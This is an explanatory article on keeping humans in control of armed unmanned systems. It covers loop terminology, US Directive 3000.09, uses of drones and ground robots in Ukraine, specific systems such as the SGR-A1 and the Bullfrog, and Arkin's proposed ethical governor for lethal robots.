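# Keeping humans in the loop for armed unmanned systems: roles, supervision and command

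## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An armed unmanned system is a vehicle or fixed device that carries a weapon and has nobody aboard. Examples include small quadcopters that drop grenades, boats loaded with explosives, ground robots with machine guns, and pilotless jets. A person steers some of these systems by radio from launch to impact, while others can find and attack a target without further help. Much of the public argument about them concerns whether a person should stay "in the loop", which usually means that somebody must approve each use of force before the weapon fires.

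The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch was applying three versions of the phrase to weapons. A human in the loop must give the command before the weapon uses force. A human on the loop oversees a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

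### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target. Military planners often break it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend asking about autonomy at each step, because a machine may work alone at one step and under close human control at the next. Suppose a unit with a small attack drone hears of an enemy armored vehicle behind a line of trees near a village.

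To find the vehicle, an operator can watch video from a scout drone, or software can scan the video and mark shapes worth a second look. Identifying it is harder, since the shape might be a tank, a wreck or a tractor under a tarpaulin. Software compares the image with patterns from its training data. A person can do the same by eye and also use information from outside the video, such as a radio report that villagers are leaving by that road. Tracking means following the vehicle as it moves, and software can take this over with relatively little controversy. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than for a machine to find the target and hand the tracking to a human.

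The next step is the decision to attack a particular vehicle at a particular moment with a particular weapon. Software can rank targets or propose one, and a commander can accept or refuse. For an attack drone, firing means committing it to its final dive, and software can choose when to do this. During the dive, a pilot can guide the drone by video, or onboard software called terminal guidance can keep the target centered in the frame and steer toward it. Terminal guidance matters most when jamming cuts the radio link. Afterward, a person or a program compares images from before and after the attack to assess what the drone hit and whether a second attack is necessary.

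The "human" in the loop is usually a small team. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera, takes three to six people. They include a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator who watches sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

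### Four versions of the same attack

The attack on the vehicle behind the trees can run in four ways.

| Version | How the attack runs | If the operator does nothing | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot flies the drone by video, spots the vehicle and steers into it | No attack | The drone crashes or drifts off course |
| Human in the loop | The drone flies itself to the area, software marks the vehicle, and a person approves the attack | No attack | No attack, unless the person has already approved it and terminal guidance can finish the dive |
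| Human on the loop | Software marks the vehicle and begins the attack while a person watches | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it, unless the designers made lost contact a reason to abort |
| Human out of the loop | A person launches the drone toward an area, and software picks a vehicle there and attacks it | The attack goes ahead | No difference |

Remote control and a human in the loop differ in who flies the aircraft, but neither allows an attack unless a person acts. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the person stops it, so inattention, confusion or a slow screen can have the same effect as consent. Supervision also depends on a working link. Heavy jamming can turn an on-the-loop weapon into an out-of-the-loop weapon in the middle of an attack.

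### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

American policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. These definitions date from 2023, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a revision within 90 days.

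Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version used the term "human operator" and that the new text drops "human", though it still defines an operator as a person. A specific target group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon may perform many tasks itself, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages.

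Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The match is inexact, partly because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users *intend* them to do, so the same drone can meet both definitions.

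### Where the borders blur

Whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and works out an intercept course. The human is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the final intercept.

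The directive treats homing missiles of this kind as semi-autonomous, provided crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space it searches when it switches on, contains only targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends on tactics as well as hardware, and the same missile fired into a crowded sky would fit it less well. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines a successor that finds its target with a computer vision algorithm and that nobody can recall after launch. Horowitz sees the smarter seeker as the only change. That seems right for a narrow basket, but as the basket widens, more of the target selection happens after the pilot's last decision.

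Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive when a target appears, are also hard to fit into these categories. The Israeli Harpy could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, could plausibly carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target, which puts a human in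 the loop.

A drone with terminal guidance seems to keep a human in the loop, because a person has normally chosen the target before the software takes over. For example, pilots flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for most of the mission, and the guidance could pursue the selected target if the link dropped. The human role was less clear in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision and keep adjusting their course after losing the signal.

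When an operator selects a group of targets, it is unclear how much choice the operator can leave to the drone. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular tank formation seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The 2023 text does not settle whether a swarm that then hunts single tanks across the area is finishing the engagement a commander approved or selecting new targets.

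Lundgren and Wood accept the Pentagon's definition as a starting point but find it too broad to be of much use alone, since it covers missile interceptors and even land mines (which a separate clause excludes from the directive's scope). They would add which functions the machine performs alone and whether it targets people or objects. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, but added the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think that is also too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill. CSIS complains instead that people still read the definition as being about the drone, when the choice of target is moving into software that directs many drones at once.

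### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the attacker whatever the weapon is called. Three of its duties come up often in arguments about autonomy.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. In the example, the attacker must have good reason to think the shape behind the trees is an enemy fighting vehicle.

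*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a family is sheltering beside the vehicle, somebody has to weigh their likely deaths against the value of destroying it. Experts cited by KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, say people should never hand that judgment to a machine.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and warn civilians of the attack. The attacker must also call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This is one reason it matters whether anyone can still stop a weapon after launch.

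### The dispute over the word "loop"

Many American officials have believed that policy requires a human in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, told reporters that Pentagon policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Providence, Pentagon policy promised a human in the loop only in the 2022 review of nuclear weapons policy.

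Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, wants to drop the "loop" vocabulary. He argues that it implies continuous human oversight of the fighting, which even existing conventional weapons lack. A pilot who has fired a radar-guided missile cannot overrule it, yet few people regard that missile as out of control. The requirement that matters to Horowitz is an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone who will answer for it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to the word for the opposite reason. It sets no minimum for what the human contributes, so someone who is not paying attention is as much "in the loop" as someone who understands the target. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control". Horowitz writes that the United States has opposed that standard because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet.

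The case for keeping the word, or finding an equally blunt one, is that the substitutes can hide the fact that a person no longer makes a particular decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts how, as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, he authorized fire on the wrong location and two of his own men were wounded. He accepts that machines could have helped him, but objects to letting them make the decision instead of informing it. "Human judgment" can blur that distinction, as one of Horowitz's own examples shows. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a later generation that a commander sends to hunt enemy bombers, and that launches missiles once its software identifies them. He reasonably counts the commander's order as human judgment. But a person no longer decides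 on each bomber, and the term hides that change because it describes both generations equally well.

Horowitz is right about the policy and that the word is ambiguous. Specifying which decision a person makes would fix this, because people use "the loop" for three different activities. Approving a shot means saying yes to a particular target before the weapon fires. Supervising a system means watching it work, with the power to stop it. Commanding an operation means deciding whether force may be used at all, with which weapons and within what limits, often before any target has appeared.

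Real weapons combine these activities differently. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, is normally under direct human control. When more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, in which people still command and supervise the gun but don't approve each shot. With the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, a person approves the launch but can't stop the missile afterward. Each activity can also become a formality. The operator of the Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has so little time to certify the target that some critics consider the human already out of the loop. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, doubts that supervision will give anyone the chance to pause, question and stop an active system.

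Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as deputy secretary of defense, said that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force." Her statement is about command and responsibility, and it could be true of all four versions of the drone attack, including the one in which no one chose the vehicle or could call the drone back. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, nevertheless took it to mean that a human stays in the loop for lethal decisions.

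## What jobs do these machines do alongside soldiers?

Most machines that work alongside soldiers never fire at anything. In Ukraine, ground robots mainly carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded people back. A smaller set of jobs, such as guarding a border, shooting down drones and flying beside crewed fighters, involves decisions to fire. The table shows the usual arrangement for nine jobs, though some weapons depart from it.

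| Job | What the machine does | What people still do | Who decides to fire | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Films an area from the air or ground | Choose where to look, interpret the video | Nobody, though others attack what it finds | Jamming, bad weather, mistaken identification |
| Carrying supplies | Hauls loads over the last few kilometers | Load it, plan the route, steer or watch | Nobody | Mines, drones, mud, lost signal |
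| Evacuating the wounded | Carries a casualty to the rear | Get the casualty aboard, steer, give treatment at the other end | Nobody | As for supplies, with a patient aboard |
| Laying and clearing mines | Places mines, or handles explosives at a distance | Choose the place, control the arm | Whoever orders the mine laid | Missed devices, wrong victims |
| Acting as a decoy | Draws fire or attention | Plan the route and timing | Nobody on the decoy's side, usually | Defenders learn to spot it |
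| Guarding a fixed line | Detects, tracks and challenges intruders | Judge who the intruder is | An operator in a control room | False alarms, misread intentions |
| Fire support | Carries a gun or explosives toward the enemy | Steer, aim or confirm the target, reload | A remote operator | Lost link, jams, empty magazines |
| Air and drone defense | Finds, tracks and aims at aircraft | Approve the shot, or supervise an automatic mode | An operator, with seconds to act | Jams, poor light, too many targets |
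| Flying beside crewed aircraft | Flies itself, carries sensors and missiles | Assign tasks, order the shot | A pilot or other operator | Software errors, lost link |

### Scouting, mines and decoys

Scouting is probably the most common of these jobs. A small quadcopter hovers over a road while its pilot, and perhaps a second person, watches the video. The drone may be unarmed, but whoever approves a strike often sees the target only through its camera, so a mistake in identification carries over into the attack. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps who say ground robots also give commanders a shared live picture, which lets them coordinate units directly without waiting for approval to move up and down the hierarchy.

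Robots can also carry antitank mines to a road and set them down, which spares engineers a slow job in view of enemy drones. The operator's choice of where to lay a mine is the last human decision about whom it kills, because an ordinary antitank mine, once armed, explodes under any vehicle heavy enough to trigger it, whether a tank or a farmer's truck.

To clear explosives, a technician steers a robot's arm from a safe distance and watches through its cameras. The US Navy and Marine Corps have a deal for 34 large T7 robots to do this work (Fletcher, *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, 2026). Losing a robot to a bomb is acceptable, but missing a device is worse because people then walk or drive over ground they believe is safe.

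Decoys matter mainly for their effect on the other side's decisions. Russia sends cheap foam and plywood drones called Gerberas toward Ukraine among its Shahed attack drones. This gives Ukrainian air-defense crews more objects to judge in very little time, and they must either work out which ones are dangerous or fire at all of them. They can't ignore the Gerberas, because some carry a small warhead.

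### Supply and evacuation in Ukraine

Trucks can still deliver supplies to points behind the Ukrainian front, but closer in, small drones attack almost anything that moves. Bidochko describes loads passing from trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduces the amount that can go forward and creates a pattern that Russian scouts may notice. Ground robots have taken over part of the last stretch, where the risk to a driver is too high. Heavy aerial drones also carry supplies, and some of the most forward positions rely on them almost entirely.

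The best-known numbers come from Ukraine's Defense Ministry, which counts missions through DELTA, the military's battlefield software. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) lists 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, or roughly one every two minutes by August. The total for the eight months is about 111,000. These are the ministry's own figures, and it presumably counts a short run with a few boxes of ammunition the same as an evacuation that takes all night.

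Figures from individual Ukrainian units show how heavily they use ground robots for logistics. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and combat accounts for 2 percent. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 a year later. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment uses robots for up to 90 percent of its deliveries. Bidochko's figures all come from the units themselves, which are among Ukraine's most enthusiastic users of robots, so the averages for the whole army could be much lower. The small share of combat is easier to believe, because a unit seeking publicity would have more reason to exaggerate it.

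Evacuation is harder than supply because a wounded soldier can die on the way. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and too exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon ground robot to collect a casualty. It traveled about 12 kilometers each way, and the mission took 12 hours. A first-person-view drone hit the robot and its crew briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded soldier survived. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it now uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers.

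Other rescues have used up several machines. One soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions, and Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him before a seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometer trip. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drones and artillery attacking robots as they collect the wounded. The mission totals don't show how many robots Ukraine loses, so the program's overall cost is hard to judge. Bidochko argues that heavy robot losses are acceptable because the alternative was sending rescue teams over the same ground repeatedly. This is convincing for the trapped soldier, since several rescuers could have died in place of the six robots. It is less convincing for a routine delivery that could wait a day or go by air.

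Robots have not made armored ambulances unnecessary. *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine has an 80 percent shortage of armored vehicles for medical evacuation. The company has an interest in selling both, but its claim is plausible because an ambulance can carry a medic, while a patient on a robot may have to wait hours for treatment.

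### Armed ground robots

Combat missions are few but receive most of the attention. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea. The robot drove ashore and fired on targets with a remotely operated machine gun whose software helps with aiming. Soldiers of Ukraine's 123rd Brigade ran the operation and said it was probably the first of its kind in the world. Two years earlier, Ukrainian commandos raided the same spit in person.

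Ukrainian units have also described robots taking and holding ground. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots. By its account, a robot loaded with explosives blew up at a dugout, and the Russian soldiers inside surrendered when a second robot approached. Drones then guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines, where people had to take custody of them. Later that year, officers of the Third Army Corps said that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for about 45 days. Crews brought it back every couple of days to reload it and charge its batteries.

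Both accounts come from the units involved and both are possible, but "held" can mislead. A machine gun covering an approach can stop infantry from crossing it, but it can't search a basement, clear its own jam or report noises in the night to its commander. In these cases a person also operated the weapon remotely, so the gunner was away from the gun but still made the decision to fire.

The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program began with light, medium and heavy designs meant to scout or fight ahead of crewed armor. The medium prototype carried a 30-millimeter cannon and a machine gun. In a June 2021 test at Fort Dix, New Jersey, soldiers checked that they could operate its turret from a separate control vehicle, a modified Bradley armored troop carrier, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details First Live Fire Test With Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium Prototype* (2021). In the Army's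 early trials, each robot needed two soldiers, one to drive and the other to work the weapon and sensors. The Army hoped that better software would eventually let one person control several robots.

In 2023 the Army gave up the three sizes for a single light chassis, and in May 2025 it canceled that program too, as part of a wider reorganization. Army leaders objected mainly to the price, since a cheap drone could destroy a robot that cost millions of dollars. Later in 2025 the Army asked companies for much cheaper ground robots. It also continued with the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, an unarmed carrier for a squad's gear. The Army's choices therefore ended up fairly close to Ukraine's practice of using robots primarily to carry supplies and secondarily as gun platforms.

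### Guarding a fixed line: the SGR-A1

South Korea's SGR-A1 was an early attempt to give a sentry's job to a machine. Samsung Techwin, then the arms business of the Samsung group, unveiled it in 2006 for use along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. It combined daylight and heat-sensing cameras with a light machine gun, and its software was supposed to distinguish people from animals and moving branches. It could also issue a verbal challenge to someone who came close and detect a spoken password. In 2010 the South Korean army tested some of the guns at a guard post in the zone.

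Automated cameras were attractive for border surveillance because watching an empty strip of land for hours is dull work that people do badly. In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border defenses unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to say he was defecting. An automated camera might have detected him before he got there.

The same incident shows the problem with letting such a gun fire by itself. A defector and an infiltrator may wear the same uniform and take the same path, so a guard would have to judge the man's intentions. A password challenge is little help when he has no way of knowing the password. Supporters of the gun could argue that it needs only to detect a person, because almost nobody may enter the zone and anyone there must be an enemy, but that rule would treat a defector as an enemy too.

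Whether the SGR-A1 could fire without approval has never been clear. In 2007 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted a Samsung engineer who thought a person should make the final decision, but it also reported an automatic mode in which the robot could make it. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could watch automatically but could not fire automatically. The company may have changed the design, the earlier report may have been wrong, or the hardware may have allowed automatic fire while the army's rules forbade it. Such rules would protect people approaching the gun less than hardware that can't fire unless an operator acts, because the army could change the rules overnight.

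### Drone defense: the Bullfrog

The Bullfrog, built by the Texas company Allen Control Systems, is an ordinary machine gun on a motorized base with cameras and aiming software. In July 2026 the company announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a pair of small vehicles that now defeats drones mostly by electronic means. The gun is meant to save expensive missiles. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) compares Iranian Shahed drones at about $35,000 with interceptors at about $4 million.

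Software detects a drone, identifies it, follows it and aims the gun, then presents the target to an operator, who must approve before the gun fires. The Marine version is therefore a human-in-the-loop weapon, but by choice. Futurism's *Computer Vision Murder* reports that an executive of the company told Wired the gun was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was waiting for the government to decide what it needed. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) puts the first contract, for a prototype, at $6.2 million.

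Much of what the public knows about the Bullfrog's performance comes from its maker, which claims an effective range of about 800 meters, success against drones of up to 1,320 pounds, and a cost per kill as low as $10. The last figure can only cover ammunition. Jeans reported for Reuters that each Bullfrog costs around $350,000, so one gun would have to shoot down 35,000 drones for its purchase price to average $10 per kill.

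Jeans also watched a demonstration for the Army and investors at a ranch in Austin. The gun brought down one drone in flames after a burst of about six rounds. Later it jammed, and the drones flew toward it and away again unharmed. After an Army exercise, the company listed switching between targets, durability and performance in low light as areas to improve, according to C-UAS Hub's *ACS demonstrates Bullfrog system to US Army*. Those are serious weaknesses in a weapon against drones, which often come in groups and at night. But they date from earlier versions, and the company says the Army and Navy have since deployed the gun.

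TechSpot noticed that the company's own footage shows the Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and found no visible software protection against selecting people. It concludes that the operator's button press "means little" when software has done everything before it. That seems too strong, because the operator can still prevent an attack by not pressing the button. The value of this check depends on how much time the operator has and whether he or she can see anything the software can't. Quick approval is probably good enough for an attack on a drone over an empty field. Before approving an attack on a person on the ground, the operator would have to judge whether that person is a fighter, is surrendering or is wounded, and an aiming camera may not show this.

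### Flying beside crewed aircraft

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed jets collaborative combat aircraft. Their job is to carry extra missiles for crewed fighters and extend the fighters' sensor coverage. In June 2026 the service ordered General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury into production. Officials then wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

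Both prototypes have now fired a missile. In July, a Fury took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's software received data on a target's position and movement. An operator then ordered the aircraft to attack, and it launched an AIM-120 (AMRAAM) missile. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive describing this sequence. In November, a Vengeance fired the same type of missile from an internal bay, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both aircraft were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million for the program in fiscal 2027, plus $150 million for advance procurement.

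The American live-fire tests showed that an operator's order can reach the aircraft and pass from it to the missile. However, the targets existed only as data, and the July missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Turkey and Australia had already gone further in December 2025, when uncrewed jets from each country fired missiles at real target drones.

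The US Air Force wrote in its statement on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons." The decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. Yet in the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the service's most critical weapons programs, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

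These statements are consistent if the operator chooses a target and software then handles the steps up to launch, which matches Anduril's account of the July shot. They would conflict if "parameters" came to mean a type of aircraft and an area of sky, as in the bomber hunt that Horowitz imagines, but the stated policy currently excludes this. It is less clear what "at all times" means for an aircraft that fights beyond the operator's line of sight, where an enemy may jam the link between the order and the launch.

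The program's one known accident so far did not involve weapons. On April 6, 2026, a Vengeance prototype crashed shortly after takeoff, destroying the aircraft but hurting no one. The maker traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, changed the software, and resumed flights in May, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). A pilot aboard might have felt the problem and corrected it, but might also have died in the crash.

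### Do the robots replace soldiers?

A vehicle with nobody aboard still needs people to prepare, steer, arm and repair it. CSIS estimates that a single hit by a first-person-view drone takes three to six people. Ground robots also need people to load them, choose a route, drive them by video and repair them afterward. If a robot gets stuck, the unit has to send people or another robot to fetch it, or abandon it. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion for its ground robots, and a battalion usually has several hundred soldiers.

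Better software reduces some of this work but adds other tasks. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) describes a robot that drove itself for almost 20 kilometers. Soldiers first had to scan the route to build the map it followed. The crew still worked during the trip, watching for mines and Russian drones instead of steering. This could make the trip safer, and in time one crew might handle more robots.

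An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse'*, that the new aircraft need an "order of magnitude" fewer personnel than the traditional model. Part of the reason is that software, unlike a fighter pilot, doesn't need regular flights to stay proficient, so the aircraft can fly less often. That would reduce staffing in peacetime, but it is little help in estimating how many people a squadron needs when its drones fly every day in a war.

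In an April 2026 exercise at Edwards, airmen checked Anduril's Fury aircraft before and after each flight, loaded and unloaded its weapons, and gave it tasks while it taxied and flew, according to *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Anduril told Air Force Times that a handful of maintainers with a couple of days' training could prepare the aircraft for its next flight, and that operators ran it from a rugged laptop. But Anduril's own technicians also worked on the aircraft, so counting only the airmen understates the labor. Flying a few sorties from a well-equipped base is also easier than weeks of combat with battle damage and missing parts.

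Robots replace soldiers' dangerous trips more than they replace the soldiers. Carrying the 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tons a month on foot, at 25 kilograms a load, would take 12,000 trips, or about 400 a day, through ground that Russian drones watch constantly. The robots save fewer trips on foot than that, because motorcycles and pickups would have carried much of the load. Even so, a driver who loses a robot can start another one the same afternoon, which greatly helps an army short of infantry even if its total headcount stays the same.

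## Would a machine obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that armed robots could obey the laws of war better than people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects robots to be imperfect but thinks soldiers break the rules often enough that robots could still do better, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

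Arkin's best point is probably that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man is reaching for a phone or a pistol may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. An army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the man's intention is clear. A robot also feels no fear, anger or desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin expects robots to carry better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. He also hopes they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their misconduct.

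Several of these benefits don't require the machine to choose its own targets. Someone steering an armed robot from a bunker is in no danger from the man with the phone either, and an unarmed camera can record misconduct. Arkin replies that drone crews have also killed civilians while completely safe themselves, and that distance can make killing feel less real. His reply is fair, but it means the case for autonomy depends mainly on removing human emotion and error from the decision. It also requires the machine to identify people at least as well as a soldier would. The self-protection argument weakens further when a robot is guarding other people, because they may be hurt or killed while it holds its fire.

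### The survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental health team, which anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a fellow soldier or Marine who had injured or killed an innocent person.

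Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. That fits Arkin's argument fairly well. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* was more reassuring, saying that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. This may be true of torture, but a tenth of the respondents had admitted to some mistreatment.

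The survey is weaker evidence for what Arkin most needs to show, because it covered attitudes and mostly nonlethal misconduct and did not measure how often soldiers shot the wrong person. Some of the figures are also uncertain. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) write that 44 percent of soldiers in the same survey would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 percent. The difference may come from how unanswered questions were treated.

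Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' behavior may be easier to change than Arkin assumes. A general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his troops, in which unit leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. The share who admitted to unnecessarily damaging private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

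There was no untrained control group, and the second group of soldiers had recently heard the right answers from their own commanders, so the true effect on conduct may be smaller. Still, a short course that costs almost nothing could have removed more than half of one kind of misconduct. It is fairer to compare a future robot with a well-trained soldier than with the average respondent in 2006, who was not well trained.

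### How the ethical governor would veto a shot

Arkin's team designed software called an ethical governor, which sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first turns sensor readings, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then checks them against two sets of coded rules. The first set contains prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war, and a single violation blocks the attack. The second contains obligations from the mission's orders, at least one of which must require the attack before the weapon can fire.

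If the attack passes, the governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians. The full condition for firing is

permission = (no prohibition applies) AND (some obligation applies) AND (expected civilian harm ≤ the limit for this target).

The team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the cemetery as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It allowed that risk based on a table that matched five levels of military importance with four levels of civilian harm. The researchers made up the table's values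 for the demonstration.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) define the outcome with a logical "exclusive or", so a human override reverses the governor's output, whether that was to permit or forbid lethal force.

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Forbids fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Permits fire | No | Can fire |
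| Permits fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can immediately stop a permitted shot. Firing against a veto requires coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must also read an explanation of each rule the shot would break and check it off, and the system then notifies military lawyers and higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might be wise to leave out the option to override a veto, so that the governor could only err toward holding fire.

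The exclusive-or rule would be dangerous if engineers applied it literally. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop a permitted attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws permission. If the override is still on, it would now reverse the governor's refusal, and the weapon could fire. Separate controls for stopping and authorizing fire would prevent this.

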